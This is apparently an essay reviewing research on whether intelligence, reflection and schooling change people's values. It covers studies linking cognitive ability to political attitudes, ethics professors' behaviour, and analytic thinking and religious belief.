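Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, used data on 7,070 British people born in 1970, who took ability tests at age ten and answered questions about their social attitudes at thirty. The researchers estimated each child's general intelligence, the ability that seems to lie behind performance on many different tests. Adults who opposed racism also tended to approve of working women, be socially liberal and trust the democratic system. The brighter children were more likely to hold these attitudes at thirty, and the results for men and women were very similar.

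Deary and colleagues call the association strong, but it looks weaker when each test is taken separately. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) reports that the children's scores on four tests correlated with later racism at between −.12 and −.23. The underlying association could still be strong, because single tests and short questionnaires are imprecise, which lowers the measured correlation. If half the variation in each measure were random error, a true correlation of −.40 would be measured as −.20.

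Since the tests came first, adult opinions can't have influenced the scores. But some parents may have taught their children both a large vocabulary and tolerance.

Educational qualifications explained only part of the association. Among people with the same qualifications, those who had been brighter as children still tended to be more liberal at thirty. Occupational class explained none of the association. However, people in less professional jobs trusted the political system less, as did people whose parents had held such jobs. Perhaps the system had done less for them, and their distrust was a judgement about how well it worked rather than a difference in values.

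### The size of the differences

Onraet and colleagues pooled 67 samples on right-wing attitudes (84,017 participants) and 23 on prejudice (27,011 participants). Cognitive ability had an average correlation of −.20 with right-wing attitudes and −.19 with prejudice. The last column of the table expresses each correlation as a number of people, assuming that ability and attitudes both follow a bell curve. With no correlation, every figure in that column would be 50.

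| Attitude | Correlation with ability | Of 100 people above average in ability, number below average on the attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | −.30 | 60 |
| Ethnocentrism (prejudice against ethnic outsiders in general) | −.28 | 59 |
| Dogmatism | −.17 | 55 |
| Prejudice against specific groups | −.16 | 55 |
| Conservatism | −.13 | 54 |

Someone who guessed that an intelligent stranger was less conservative than average would be wrong 46 times in 100. Results also varied widely between studies, and chance explains only about 6 percent of the variation in the findings on right-wing attitudes. In one European sample of 1,946 men, the more intelligent men tended to be more conservative.

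Onraet and colleagues describe a theory that could explain these results, in which right-wing ideologies appeal to people who find complexity hard to handle because they offer a simple and orderly picture of society. In support, they cite experiments by Eidelman and colleagues (2012), who reported that people endorsed conservative ideas more strongly when they were distracted, hurried or had been drinking. If that is right, mental effort affects the answers people give. But people may only be falling back on familiar ideas when they can't concentrate, and the experiments don't show what they would want after years of reflection.

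### Whom people dislike

The psychologists Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, doubt that brighter people are less prejudiced overall. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that they analysed data on the verbal ability of 5,914 Americans and their attitudes to 24 groups. People with lower ability expressed more prejudice against groups they saw as liberal or unconventional, such as atheists and gay people, and against groups people have little choice about belonging to, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher ability expressed more prejudice against groups that are conservative, conventional or joined by choice, such as religious fundamentalists. Overall bias was about the same among people with the lowest and highest ability.

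The correlation between ability and prejudice therefore depends partly on which groups researchers ask about. Onraet and colleagues list ethnic groups, women, gay people and the elderly as typical targets of prejudice. If more studies had asked about fundamentalists, the average correlation would probably have been closer to zero.

The two kinds of dislike may not be equally bad. A fundamentalist can give up his beliefs but not his ethnic origin, and many people think it is fairer to judge others by what they choose. A person who comes to judge people only by their choices has arguably changed her values, even if she dislikes as many people as before.

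In a CBS News report, Brandt suggests that people at both ends of the ability scale dislike those they disagree with. This explanation fits an earlier study by Hodson and Busseri (2012), whose abstract the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman reprints. Among 15,874 British people, including those Deary and colleagues had studied, low childhood intelligence predicted adult racism largely because it predicted conservative ideology. If Brandt is right, intelligence influences which side people take but not how they treat the other side. Similarly, Stanovich found that myside bias is about as common among intelligent people as among others.

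Brandt and Crawford also think that brighter people can invent more convincing justifications for their prejudices, according to Pacific Standard's *Trump Supporters Are Prejudiced—and So Are You*. That would make those prejudices harder to correct, but there is no sign that the justifications make brighter people more prejudiced, since people of high and low intelligence show similar levels of bias.

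### Comparing brothers and sisters

Suppose two sisters have IQs of 120 and 110 and are both liberals like their parents, while two brothers in another family have IQs of 100 and 90 and are both conservatives like theirs. Among the four, higher intelligence goes with liberalism, but only because the families differ. Within each family, both siblings have the same politics. Researchers can therefore test whether family differences explain the link by checking whether the brighter of two siblings tends to be more liberal.

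Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, compared siblings using data from over 300 families in Minnesota, many with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about fifteen and answered questions about politics in their early thirties. The researchers combined four scales into one measure of left-wing views. In the whole sample, which also included parents, people one standard deviation higher in IQ (about 15 points) were 0.35 of a standard deviation further to the left. Between siblings, the figure was 0.26. When the researchers also controlled for education and income, it was 0.23, too imprecise to rule out chance. The results for authoritarianism and social liberalism were firmer and survived these controls.

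Edwards and colleagues mention a similar comparison of about 700 Swedish siblings (Ahlskog and Oskarsson, 2022), which found the association to be about as large within families as in the whole sample.

Comparing siblings removes the effect of everything they share, such as their parents' income, politics and religion, and their childhood neighbourhood, but not the effect of a teacher, friend or university that only one of them had. These differences may matter more than the shared home. Edwards and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 12,000 pairs of twins that attributed 18 percent of the variation in political beliefs to shared environments, 42 percent to unshared ones, and 40 percent to genes.

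### Using genes as a lottery

Edwards and colleagues tried to exclude the unshared environment as well by using polygenic scores. These scores add up many small genetic differences, each weighted by its association with intelligence test performance in a large sample. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* points out that the score is fixed at conception, so no teacher or friend can change it.

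Family background can still mislead researchers who compare unrelated people. Such comparisons can pick up differences in ancestry, people's tendency to have children with partners like themselves, and the influence of parents' genes on the home they provide, according to *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019). Comparing siblings can give much weaker correlations. In *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, differences in a polygenic score for education correlated at 0.26 with differences in actual education between unrelated people, but at only 0.09 between siblings.

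The solution is to control for the parents' scores. Chance decides which of its parents' genes a child inherits, so whether a child scores above or below its parents' average is much like random assignment in an experiment. The calculation then has three steps, shown here with round numbers:

1. Estimate how much a polygenic score one standard deviation higher raises IQ, say by 0.3 of a standard deviation.
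2. Estimate how much the same difference moves people to the left, say by 0.15.
3. Divide the second figure by the first. A rise of one standard deviation in IQ would then move people 0.5 of a standard deviation to the left.

Edwards and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.54, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 0.9. They warn that this estimate is probably too high. If the true effect were 0.3, a study of this size would have had only a 40 percent chance of detecting it, and small studies tend to reach significance when chance has inflated the result. Once they controlled for education and income, the genetic estimates were too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

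The division in the third step also assumes that the genes affect politics only through intelligence. But they might also make people more open to new experiences, which could make them more liberal whatever their IQ. In PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*, Edwards acknowledges that some of the genetic variants in the score may not affect intelligence. For instance, if intelligent people tend to have children with liberals, some genes that influence politics could end up in a score meant to predict intelligence.

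Edwards and colleagues say their findings may be the strongest evidence so far that intelligence directly affects political beliefs. That seems fair, because the sibling results make it hard to attribute the whole association to the homes people grew up in. The size of the effect remains uncertain.

### Opinions and values

Intelligence could make people more liberal without changing any final goal. One statement in the Minnesota questionnaire was that the country would have far fewer problems if wealth were more equal, which is mainly a prediction. Another was that marijuana should be legal. Someone might come to agree with that because they now care more about liberty, or because they always wanted the least harmful policy and have learned that bans don't work. Intelligent people tend to know more, so some of the difference between their opinions and other people's may come from better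 information about how to achieve the same goals.

The statement that obedience is among the most important virtues for children to learn is closer to a value than to a factual belief. Statements like this are part of the authoritarianism scale, and Onraet and Edwards both found their largest effects for authoritarianism, so better information probably isn't the whole explanation. But clever people may also be more cautious about agreeing with sweeping statements, which would lower their scores even if they valued obedience as much as anyone else.

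### How much values change in adulthood

If reflection often changed people's values, studies that question the same adults repeatedly should find a lot of change. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* reviews 19 such publications, covering 25 samples. All used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, which includes security, achievement and benevolence. The review found moderate to high stability in how people ranked relative to others on each value, even after potentially life-changing events. It found only small changes in the values themselves, and these rarely matched what theories predicted.

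These changes also rarely matched the differences between people of different ages surveyed at the same time. If seventy-year-olds care more about tradition than thirty-year-olds, they may have become more traditional with age, or they may have grown up when people were generally more traditional. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring the same people repeatedly.

A stable ranking doesn't mean that nobody has changed. Suppose five new members of parliament rate the importance of equality from 0 to 10 and do so again after twenty years in office. Here are three possible outcomes:

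| | First rating | Everyone rises | People trade places | People move apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Carla | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| David | 6 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Eva | 7 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 4.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

In the first outcome, all five care more about equality than before, but their ranking is the same. In the second, the average is the same although four of the five have changed a great deal. In the third, the average and the ranking are both unchanged, yet Anna no longer cares about equality at all and Eva cares more than ever. To notice this, a researcher also has to look at the spread.

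The review's findings count most clearly against the second outcome. If reflection regularly changed adults' values in unpredictable directions, their rankings would shift substantially, but they mostly don't. The small average changes also make it unlikely that most adults move far in the same direction. The third outcome is harder to rule out using averages and rankings alone, and it is also what we would expect if reflection strengthened whatever people already cared about.

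But the values may have stayed stable because few of these adults examined them. Some of the changes that did occur seem to have followed new circumstances. Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018), cited in the review, found that women who became mothers put more weight on conservation values, which include security and tradition. Thinking about their aims might have caused this change, but so might new worries about dangers such as traffic.

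### Reflection, schooling, class and social approval

Class is the weakest explanation for why intelligent people tend to be liberal. In Britain, occupation explained none of the association between intelligence and liberalism. In Minnesota, the more intelligent sibling was to the left of the other even after researchers controlled for income and education.

Schooling explains some of it, but schooling can affect people in several ways. A degree may lead a woman to a better-paid job and so change her economic interests, teach her facts and arguments, or surround her with liberal friends. Of these, only the arguments are likely to make her examine her aims, though they might not.

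Social approval is harder to dismiss. Edwards and colleagues suggest that intelligence may help people to recognise and support prestigious beliefs. They also note that people readily follow their own side. After President Nixon introduced price controls, support for the policy among Republican activists rose from 37 to 82 percent. Their own results on economics may be another example. Earlier studies had found a weak correlation (.07) between intelligence and support for free markets, but in Minnesota more intelligent people were further to the left on economics too. The researchers speculate that intelligent people who had moved left over social issues then adopted their new allies' economic views.

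If intelligent people mainly follow respected opinion, they should be more authoritarian than others in places where respected people are authoritarian. German doctors and professors joined the Nazi Party at much higher rates than other Germans, though career advantage probably explains much of that. The theory that conservatism saves mental effort predicts similar results in every society, so the large variation between studies is some evidence against it. Researchers could compare the two explanations by repeating the sibling study in countries where educated opinion is conservative.

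Reflection is most plausible as an explanation of the difference in authoritarianism, which appears between siblings and remains after controls for education and income. But IQ tests don't measure whether teenagers question why they should obey. To find out whether reflection matters, researchers would have to ask teenagers how often they question their own aims, then check whether the more reflective of two equally intelligent siblings had changed more by age thirty.

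## Whether moral philosophers behave differently

Moral philosophers examine aims for a living, so they are a better test of what reflection does than people who merely score well on intelligence tests. If reflection corrects motives, someone who has spent thirty years thinking about duty, charity and the treatment of animals should behave at least a little better than a colleague who has spent as long on logic or chemistry.

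### Three groups of professors

In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust tested whether moral philosophers behave differently by sending a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states. They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors outside philosophy. They published the study in 2014 as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*.

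The professors first rated actions such as donating blood on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own conduct. Those who replied online could not go back and soften their ratings after seeing the later questions.

This is a test of reflection only if ethicists think more than their colleagues about moral questions in their own lives and are otherwise much like them. Schwitzgebel and Rust state both assumptions and call them plausible but unproven.

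### What they said about meat and what they ate

The groups disagreed most about eating the meat of mammals, such as beef and pork:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating it morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

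Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only 8 percentage points less likely to have eaten it the previous evening, a difference that could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Rust trust the question about the previous evening more than the one about a typical week, because it is harder to misreport. Of those who claimed to eat meat at one meal a week, 21 percent had eaten it the previous evening. Even if all those meals were dinners, the figure should have been about 14 percent.

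However, the last-meal question covers only one dinner per person, so it could easily miss a real difference. Compared with professors outside philosophy, ethicists reported 23 percent fewer meat meals a week and were 18 percent less likely to have eaten meat the evening before, which are similar differences. The three groups also seemed to under-report meat-eating about equally, so under-reporting doesn't explain why ethicists reported less. Ethicists probably did eat somewhat less meat than professors outside philosophy.

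Specialising in ethics may explain little of this difference, though. Women in the survey ate about half as much meat as men, and there were more women among the ethicists than among the other philosophers. Male ethicists reported 4.9 meat meals a week and other male philosophers 5.1, while female ethicists reported 2.6 and other female philosophers 2.5. So ethicists ate about as much meat as other philosophers of the same sex, although they were more likely to condemn eating it.

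Ethicists' opinions were related to what they ate. Of those who condemned regularly eating meat, 27 percent had eaten it the previous evening, compared with 52 percent of the rest. Those 27 percent weren't necessarily hypocrites, since someone can object to eating meat regularly and still eat it occasionally.

### Other conduct, and what the records showed

Organ donation shows the gap between opinion and conduct more clearly. Sixty percent of ethicists thought it was bad not to have an organ donor symbol on one's driving licence, compared with 42 percent of professors outside philosophy. But when asked to check their licences, 68 percent of ethicists and 69 percent of the others reported having the symbol.

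Ethicists also held the most demanding views about charity. Only 9 percent of them thought a typical professor did not need to give anything, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. Among those who gave, ethicists reported donating an average of 3.7 percent of their income, professors outside philosophy 3.6 percent and other philosophers 2.6 percent. The researchers had promised half the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they completed the questionnaire. Ethicists responded at the same rate, 59 percent, with or without the offer. Among other philosophers, the response rate was 59 percent without the offer and 67 percent with it.

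Schwitzgebel and Rust could check some answers against what people had actually done:

- **Voting.** State records showed all three groups voting about 1.1 times a year.
- **Membership of the American Philosophical Association.** Of the ethicists who were missing from the membership list, 44 percent claimed to belong, as did 39 percent of the other philosophers who were missing from it. Chance could explain the difference.
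- **Answering students.** The researchers sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students. On average, each group answered just under two of the three. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three, only 31 percent replied to them all.

The emails are an imperfect check, because some professors said afterwards that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised. But this problem would affect ethicists and chemists alike.

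The researchers gave each person one point for each of seven kinds of good conduct. Ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3 and professors outside philosophy 4.5. In earlier studies, they had found that ethicists were about as courteous at conferences as other philosophers, although environmental ethicists left less litter. Ethicists in 1930s Germany were no less likely than other professors to join the Nazi Party.

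### Missing library books

Ethicists may even be more likely than other philosophers to fail to return library books. For *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?*, Schwitzgebel looked up philosophy books in the online catalogues of 32 American and British university library systems. He chose recent, fairly obscure titles that mainly specialists would borrow, and counted a book as missing if the library listed it as missing or if it was more than a year overdue. Among the books that were off the shelf, 8.5 percent of ethics books were missing, compared with 5.7 percent of other philosophy books.

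In a second study he looked at classics written before 1900. Among those off the shelf, 16.7 percent of the ethics books were missing, compared with 8.4 percent of the others. Undergraduates probably borrow many of these classics, so the result is weaker evidence about professors.

Nobody knows who had the missing books, or how many were stolen. Ethics books were no more likely than others to be overdue, which counts against absent-minded readers as the explanation. But the result for obscure titles depends on very few books. Sixty-six ethics books were missing, compared with about 44 if they had disappeared at the same rate as the others. A handful of dishonest borrowers could account for the other 22. The study is therefore only weak evidence that ethicists take less care than others with borrowed property, and no evidence that they take more.

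### A second survey, in German

For years, Schwitzgebel and Rust led all the published quantitative research on this question, as they acknowledge in *The Behavior of Ethicists*. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schoenegger and Wagner, 2019) reports an independent test, a preregistered survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On most questions, ethicists again behaved no better than other academics. Their opinions were not consistently stricter either, and were more lenient on some questions.

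Meat was the exception, as German-speaking ethicists were more likely than other professors to object to eating it and to report avoiding it. About 30 percent of them said they ate no mammal meat, close to the 27 percent of American ethicists. Meat consumption differed more between the American and European samples than between ethicists and their colleagues, so the society a professor lives in, or the decade, may affect what she eats more than her speciality does. Both surveys relied on what professors said they ate, and ethicists who condemn meat have a special reason to understate how much they eat.

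### Whether expertise makes moral judgements steadier

Even if reflection doesn't change what philosophers do, it might give them settled opinions. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with pairs of imaginary cases. In one famous pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, you can save them by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, you can save them only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path.

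Many people approve of switching but not of pushing. Some philosophers defend the distinction with the doctrine of double effect, under which causing a death as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even when using that death as the means would be wrong. Others think that five lives outweigh one in both cases. On either view, the order in which a philosopher reads the cases shouldn't affect her judgment.

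*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with two other groups and found that changing the order of moral cases shifted all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. The philosophers' answers about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, also depended substantially on the order in which they had just read the cases, so some of them seem to have fitted their principles to the judgements they had just made.

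The philosophers may have answered too quickly. To test this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider variants of the case or other ways of describing it. They also added an epidemic problem with varying wording. In the original version, the disease is expected to kill 600 people, and a programme that saves 200 of them sounds better than one under which 400 die, though the outcomes are the same.

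The wait didn't reduce the effect of order or wording. Expertise didn't reduce it either, even among philosophers who called themselves experts on the issues in question. According to *Philosophy professors fail on basic philosophy problems*, a forum post that quotes the study, 94 percent of the philosophers had doctorates, and the effects were about as large for them as for similarly educated people in other fields.

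*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about order effects. The philosophers Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann have since tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Their results were slightly more favourable to the ethicists, who showed some of the biases but had a small advantage over laypeople in some cases.

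These experiments measure judgments about hypothetical emergencies, and a philosopher who changes her mind about the footbridge case may still want what she wanted before. A short pause is also a poor substitute for years of thought, but the philosophers who called themselves experts had presumably already put in those years. The results make it harder to believe that long reflection stops people's moral opinions from depending on accidents such as which example they saw first.

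### Philosophers' opinions in 2009 and 2020

Thirty questions appeared in both the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys, two large polls of professional philosophers. The share who accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the belief in objective moral truths, rose from 56 percent in 2009 to 62 percent in 2020.

This doesn't mean that 6 percent of philosophers had changed their minds. The organisers surveyed a much wider range of departments in 2020, and left out of the percentages those who skipped the question or didn't know the subject well enough. In 2009 they had counted such people under "other", which lowered the percentage for every view. For a fairer comparison, they picked out 100 departments similar to those in the first survey, and 648 of the 2,407 philosophers in these departments completed the 2020 survey. Even there, younger professors will have replaced some who retired, so opinion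 in a department can shift without anyone having reconsidered.

Measuring how often philosophers change their minds requires comparing the same person's answers in both years. Even that would show little about their motives, because most of the thirty questions are about topics such as time, truth and perception. The organisers first asked about eating animals in 2020, when 48 percent of philosophers thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances and 45 percent did not.

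### Why stricter opinions might not bring better conduct

Ethicists may aim only to be about as good as the people around them. Suppose an ethicist concludes that professors should give away a tenth of their income, but sees that her colleagues give about 3 percent. If she mainly wants to be no worse than they are, she will give about 3 percent too and still believe that everyone should give more. This would explain why ethicists' views on charity and organ donation were stricter than their conduct. It fits the results on meat less well, since ethicists who condemned eating meat were only about half as likely as the rest to have eaten it the night before, though they may have compared themselves with vegetarian friends. Researchers could test the explanation by telling some professors how much their colleagues really give and seeing whether their own donations change.

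Another possibility is that ethicists use their skill to excuse themselves. A philosopher who wants to keep a library book, for example, could devise a theory of property that permits it. In that case ethicists' opinions should match their conduct unusually well, because they would have adjusted the opinions to fit. Their opinions about voting did match their conduct better than other people's did. The three groups voted equally often, but the correlation between how good people thought voting was and how often they voted was .36 for ethicists, .14 for other philosophers and .01 for everyone else. The simplest explanation, as Schwitzgebel and Rust point out, is that ethicists who rarely voted had persuaded themselves that voting mattered less.

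On charity, by contrast, ethicists' behaviour matched their views less closely than that of professors outside philosophy. The correlation between what people thought a typical professor should give and what they themselves gave was .33 for ethicists and .62 for professors outside philosophy. Across all the questions combined, the three groups were about equally consistent. An ethicist looking for excuses would also be unlikely to decide that eating meat was wrong and then eat it. Some ethicists probably do rationalise, but rationalisation doesn't explain the results as a whole.

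Ethicists' scores for good conduct were no more spread out than other people's, which is evidence against the idea that reflection improves some ethicists and corrupts others. Reflection could still have good and bad effects that cancel out within one person, for example if a philosopher gives more to charity because of one argument and stops voting because of another.

Or perhaps ethicists don't apply their work to themselves. An ethicist can teach Kant's view of lying and later lie to the dean without connecting the two. Philosophers often suggested to Schwitzgebel and Rust that ethicists who work on practical questions such as abortion and poverty would behave better than those who study whether moral truths exist. The researchers found no such difference, but they had too few ethicists of each kind to rule one out.

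### What measurements before training would add

All these explanations assume that ethicists were much like other professors before they took up ethics, and nobody measured that. Their average of 4.4 points for good conduct could have come about in several ways. The starting scores here are invented:

| What ethics training did | Score before training | Score as a professor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 | 4.4 |
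| Improved people who began worse than average | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Harmed people who began better than average | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Schwitzgebel and Rust take the second possibility seriously. People with weak moral feelings might be drawn to ethics because they have to work out by argument what others feel, and argument might then bring them up to average. The third is no less plausible, since someone who already cares a lot about doing right has an obvious reason to study ethics.

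Economics majors at the University of Zurich gave to charity less often than other students, but Schwitzgebel cites Frey and Meier's finding that the difference was there from the beginning of their studies and did not grow as they took more economics. Without that starting measurement, researchers might have blamed the students' courses, which teach that rational people pursue their own interests. To study ethicists in the same way, researchers would have to record how new graduate students in philosophy behave, wait for some of them to specialise in ethics, and measure everyone again years later. Random assignment would be better, but it is practical only for something as short as a course, as in the Riverside experiment on meat.

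## Analytic thinking and religious conviction

A religion usually combines beliefs about the world, such as that God answers prayers, with a way of life. Someone can lose the beliefs and keep much of the way of life, so researchers can use religion to study whether people's motives change when their beliefs do. Psychologists have fairly good evidence that people who are more intelligent or analytic are slightly less religious, but they have had more trouble showing that thinking causes people to stop believing.

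### How strongly thinking and disbelief go together

In 2013 Miron Zuckerman, Jordan Silberman and Judith Hall pooled 63 studies and found that more intelligent people tended to be less religious. In a later analysis of 83 studies, Zuckerman and other colleagues found a correlation of −.20 to −.23 between intelligence and religious belief among students and other adults. If intelligence and religious belief both follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people with above-average intelligence would be less religious than average. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* describes the link as small but found almost everywhere, and strongest for what people say they believe. Religious behaviour is less closely related to intelligence, perhaps because people who doubt that God exists may still go to church for other reasons, such as family.

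*Do Religiosity and Spirituality Differ in Their Relationship with Crystallized Intelligence?* gives several possible explanations for why intelligent people tend to be less religious. They may think more analytically and so come to doubt what they learned as children, or they may have less need of the comfort and sense of control that religion offers. Zuckerman and his colleagues also suggested that intelligent people may be less inclined to conform. Only the first explanation depends on people thinking critically about religion.

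Amitai Shenhav, David Rand and Joshua Greene tested the first explanation in 2012 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle. People who gave the tempting wrong answers believed in God more strongly, even when the researchers controlled for general intelligence. They were also more likely to say that their belief had grown since childhood, whether or not they had a religious upbringing. This suggests that thinking style affects how belief develops, but people may misremember how devout they were as children.

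Pennycook, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers*, pooled 31 studies of the test with 15,078 participants and found that scores correlated at −.18 with religious belief. They were partly answering Finley, Tang and Schmeichel (2015), who found no reliable link in *Revisiting the Relationship between Individual Differences in Analytic Thinking and Religious Belief* when they asked people about religion before giving them the test. Finley and colleagues suspected that taking the test first made people think more analytically and so report less belief. But Pennycook and colleagues still found the link when they asked about religion in a separate session.

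The link is less consistent across countries. In 2018 Will Gervais and colleagues tested 3,461 people in 13 countries and found it in the combined data, but firmly in only three individual countries. It may also exist in the other ten, because a sample of about 270 people per country is usually too small to detect a correlation as small as −.10. *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries*, a larger study from 2025, again found that people who did better on the puzzles believed less. But a person's country probably affects her belief in God far more than her puzzle score does. A good reasoner in a devout country has usually heard better arguments for religion than against it, and may have a lot to lose by doubting.

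### Experiments meant to make people think

Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported in *Science* in 2012 that they could reduce religious belief by getting people to think analytically. In one of their four experiments, 57 Canadian students looked at pictures of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower, then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. The average was about 41 among students who saw *The Thinker* and 62 among the others. In the other experiments, people unscrambled sentences containing words such as "reason" and "ponder", or read the questions in a hard-to-read typeface.

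It would be very surprising if a photograph of a statue lowered belief by 20 points. In *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017) repeated the statue experiment with 941 people at several sites, following a plan published in advance. Those who saw *The Thinker* reported slightly more belief than the others, by 0.07 standard deviations. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be a drop of at most about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with around 0.6 in the original experiment. Another large team also failed to reproduce the original result, and Gervais has since agreed that the original experiment was too small to show much.

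Shenhav and his colleagues asked people to write a paragraph about a time when either following their intuition or reasoning carefully had turned out well or badly. Those whose paragraph favoured intuition then reported more belief in God. *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries* reports that this result also failed to replicate. The paper also tested whether answering the puzzles first reduces belief, as Finley and colleagues had proposed, and found that it doesn't.

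These failures count against the idea that a moment of analytic thinking weakens faith. They are much weaker evidence about sustained reflection, because it is hard to make people think analytically with such subtle prompts, and nobody asked the participants to consider why they believed in God. A woman who has prayed every night for thirty years might well stop after a year of reading and arguing, even if a picture of a statue had no effect on her.

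### An extra year at school

Schooling lasts longer than a laboratory task, and governments have sometimes changed how much people get. Canadian provinces raised their school-leaving ages at different times. One boy might have been free to leave school at fourteen, while a boy born a little later in the same town had to stay until fifteen. Their parents were probably about equally devout, so if the two groups of boys differ in religion as adults, the extra schooling is a likely cause.

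A new schooling law raises average schooling only slightly, because most children would have stayed at school anyway. Researchers therefore divide the change in religion by the change in schooling, much as Edwards and colleagues did with politics and IQ. Hungerman (2014), in *The effect of education on religion*, used the Canadian laws to estimate that each extra year of school lowers the share of people with a religious affiliation by four percentage points. He also calculated, according to The Economist (2014), that longer schooling explains most of the rise in the share of Canadians with no religion, from 4 percent in 1971 to 16 percent in 2001.

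Mocan and Pogorelova, in *Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs*, used the same method on school reforms in 11 European countries, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. People who stayed in school longer because of the reforms later described themselves as less religious, and they attended services and prayed less often. Since people can pray in private, the drop in prayer suggests that schooling did more than make it more respectable to skip church.

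According to The Economist, each extra year also reduced superstitious practices by 11 percentage points, though two-fifths of respondents still consulted horoscopes. Perhaps school taught people to doubt claims without evidence, which would weaken both kinds of belief. But schooling may also have affected belief indirectly, through jobs and friends, as it may with political views. People with secure jobs may feel less need for lucky charms, and those who move away from their parish may lose touch with the church.

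These studies are much better evidence of causation than the correlations with intelligence, but they measure the effect of schooling rather than reflection. Their results are also about people who would otherwise have left school as soon as the law allowed, so they can't show how a doctorate in philosophy affects someone's faith.

### Education and evolution

Education doesn't always bring believers closer to the views of non-believers. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff analysed large American surveys in 2017 and found that people with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along religious and political lines over human evolution and the Big Bang. They found little sign of this on less contentious subjects, such as genetically modified food.

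Identity-protective cognition would explain the pattern if well-educated believers used their knowledge to defend their church's teaching. The pattern could also arise because education changes who stays in the church. Suppose 40 of 100 members of a strict church accept evolution, and all 100 go to university. Twenty of the 40 then leave the church. Of the 80 members who remain, 20 accept evolution, so the share has fallen from 40 to 25 percent although nobody has changed their mind. A survey taken afterwards would show that educated members of the church were especially likely to reject evolution.

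Drummond and Fischhoff surveyed people at one point in time, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, accepting evolution doesn't require a person to change her final goals. Many Christians accept it and still want to serve God.

### Philosophers who study religion

Philosophers of religion examine arguments about God for a living. In other surveys, 60 to 73 percent of them believed in a god, compared with 12 to 24 percent of other philosophers. Reading the arguments might have persuaded them, or believers might be more likely to choose the subject.

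De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked 139 philosophers of religion about their beliefs and how these had changed. Eighty-five were theists (nearly all Christian), 25 were atheists and 8 were agnostics. About 44 percent said a religious upbringing or identity had drawn them to the field. Seventeen had gone from belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way. Twenty-five reported little or no change. Another 23 thought their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and 22 had become less dogmatic without giving up their beliefs.

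De Cruz points out that a larger share of the atheists and agnostics had changed sides. Twelve of the 33 had once been believers, while only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics. This could give the impression that studying the arguments tends to destroy faith. But there were far more believers to begin with, so one should also ask what share of each starting group changed. De Cruz didn't count how many had believed at the start, but her other figures allow a rough estimate:

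| | Began as believers | Began as non-believers |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the same side | 74 | 21 |
| Changed sides | 17 | 13 |
| Share who changed sides | 19% | 38% |

On this estimate, nearly three-quarters started as believers, and the non-believers were about twice as likely to change sides. The estimate leaves out people with more complicated beliefs, and some respondents changed their minds several times. The survey also covers only people who stayed in the field, so it misses students who lost their faith after reading Hume and left, and atheists who left because they found the subject pointless. The numbers therefore can't show which way the arguments push people in general, but they do show that people who study the same arguments can move in opposite directions.

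Some respondents credited arguments with changing their minds. One began to lose his faith while reading Hume's *Dialogues* in his second year at university, and felt lost and ashamed when he realised he no longer believed. Another started as an atheist but found, after examining many arguments, that those for God seemed stronger. A third said he was already convinced that God did not exist when he read a debate in which the believer argued very badly. The debate made him willing to call himself an atheist, because he wanted to be on the side of people who cared about reason.

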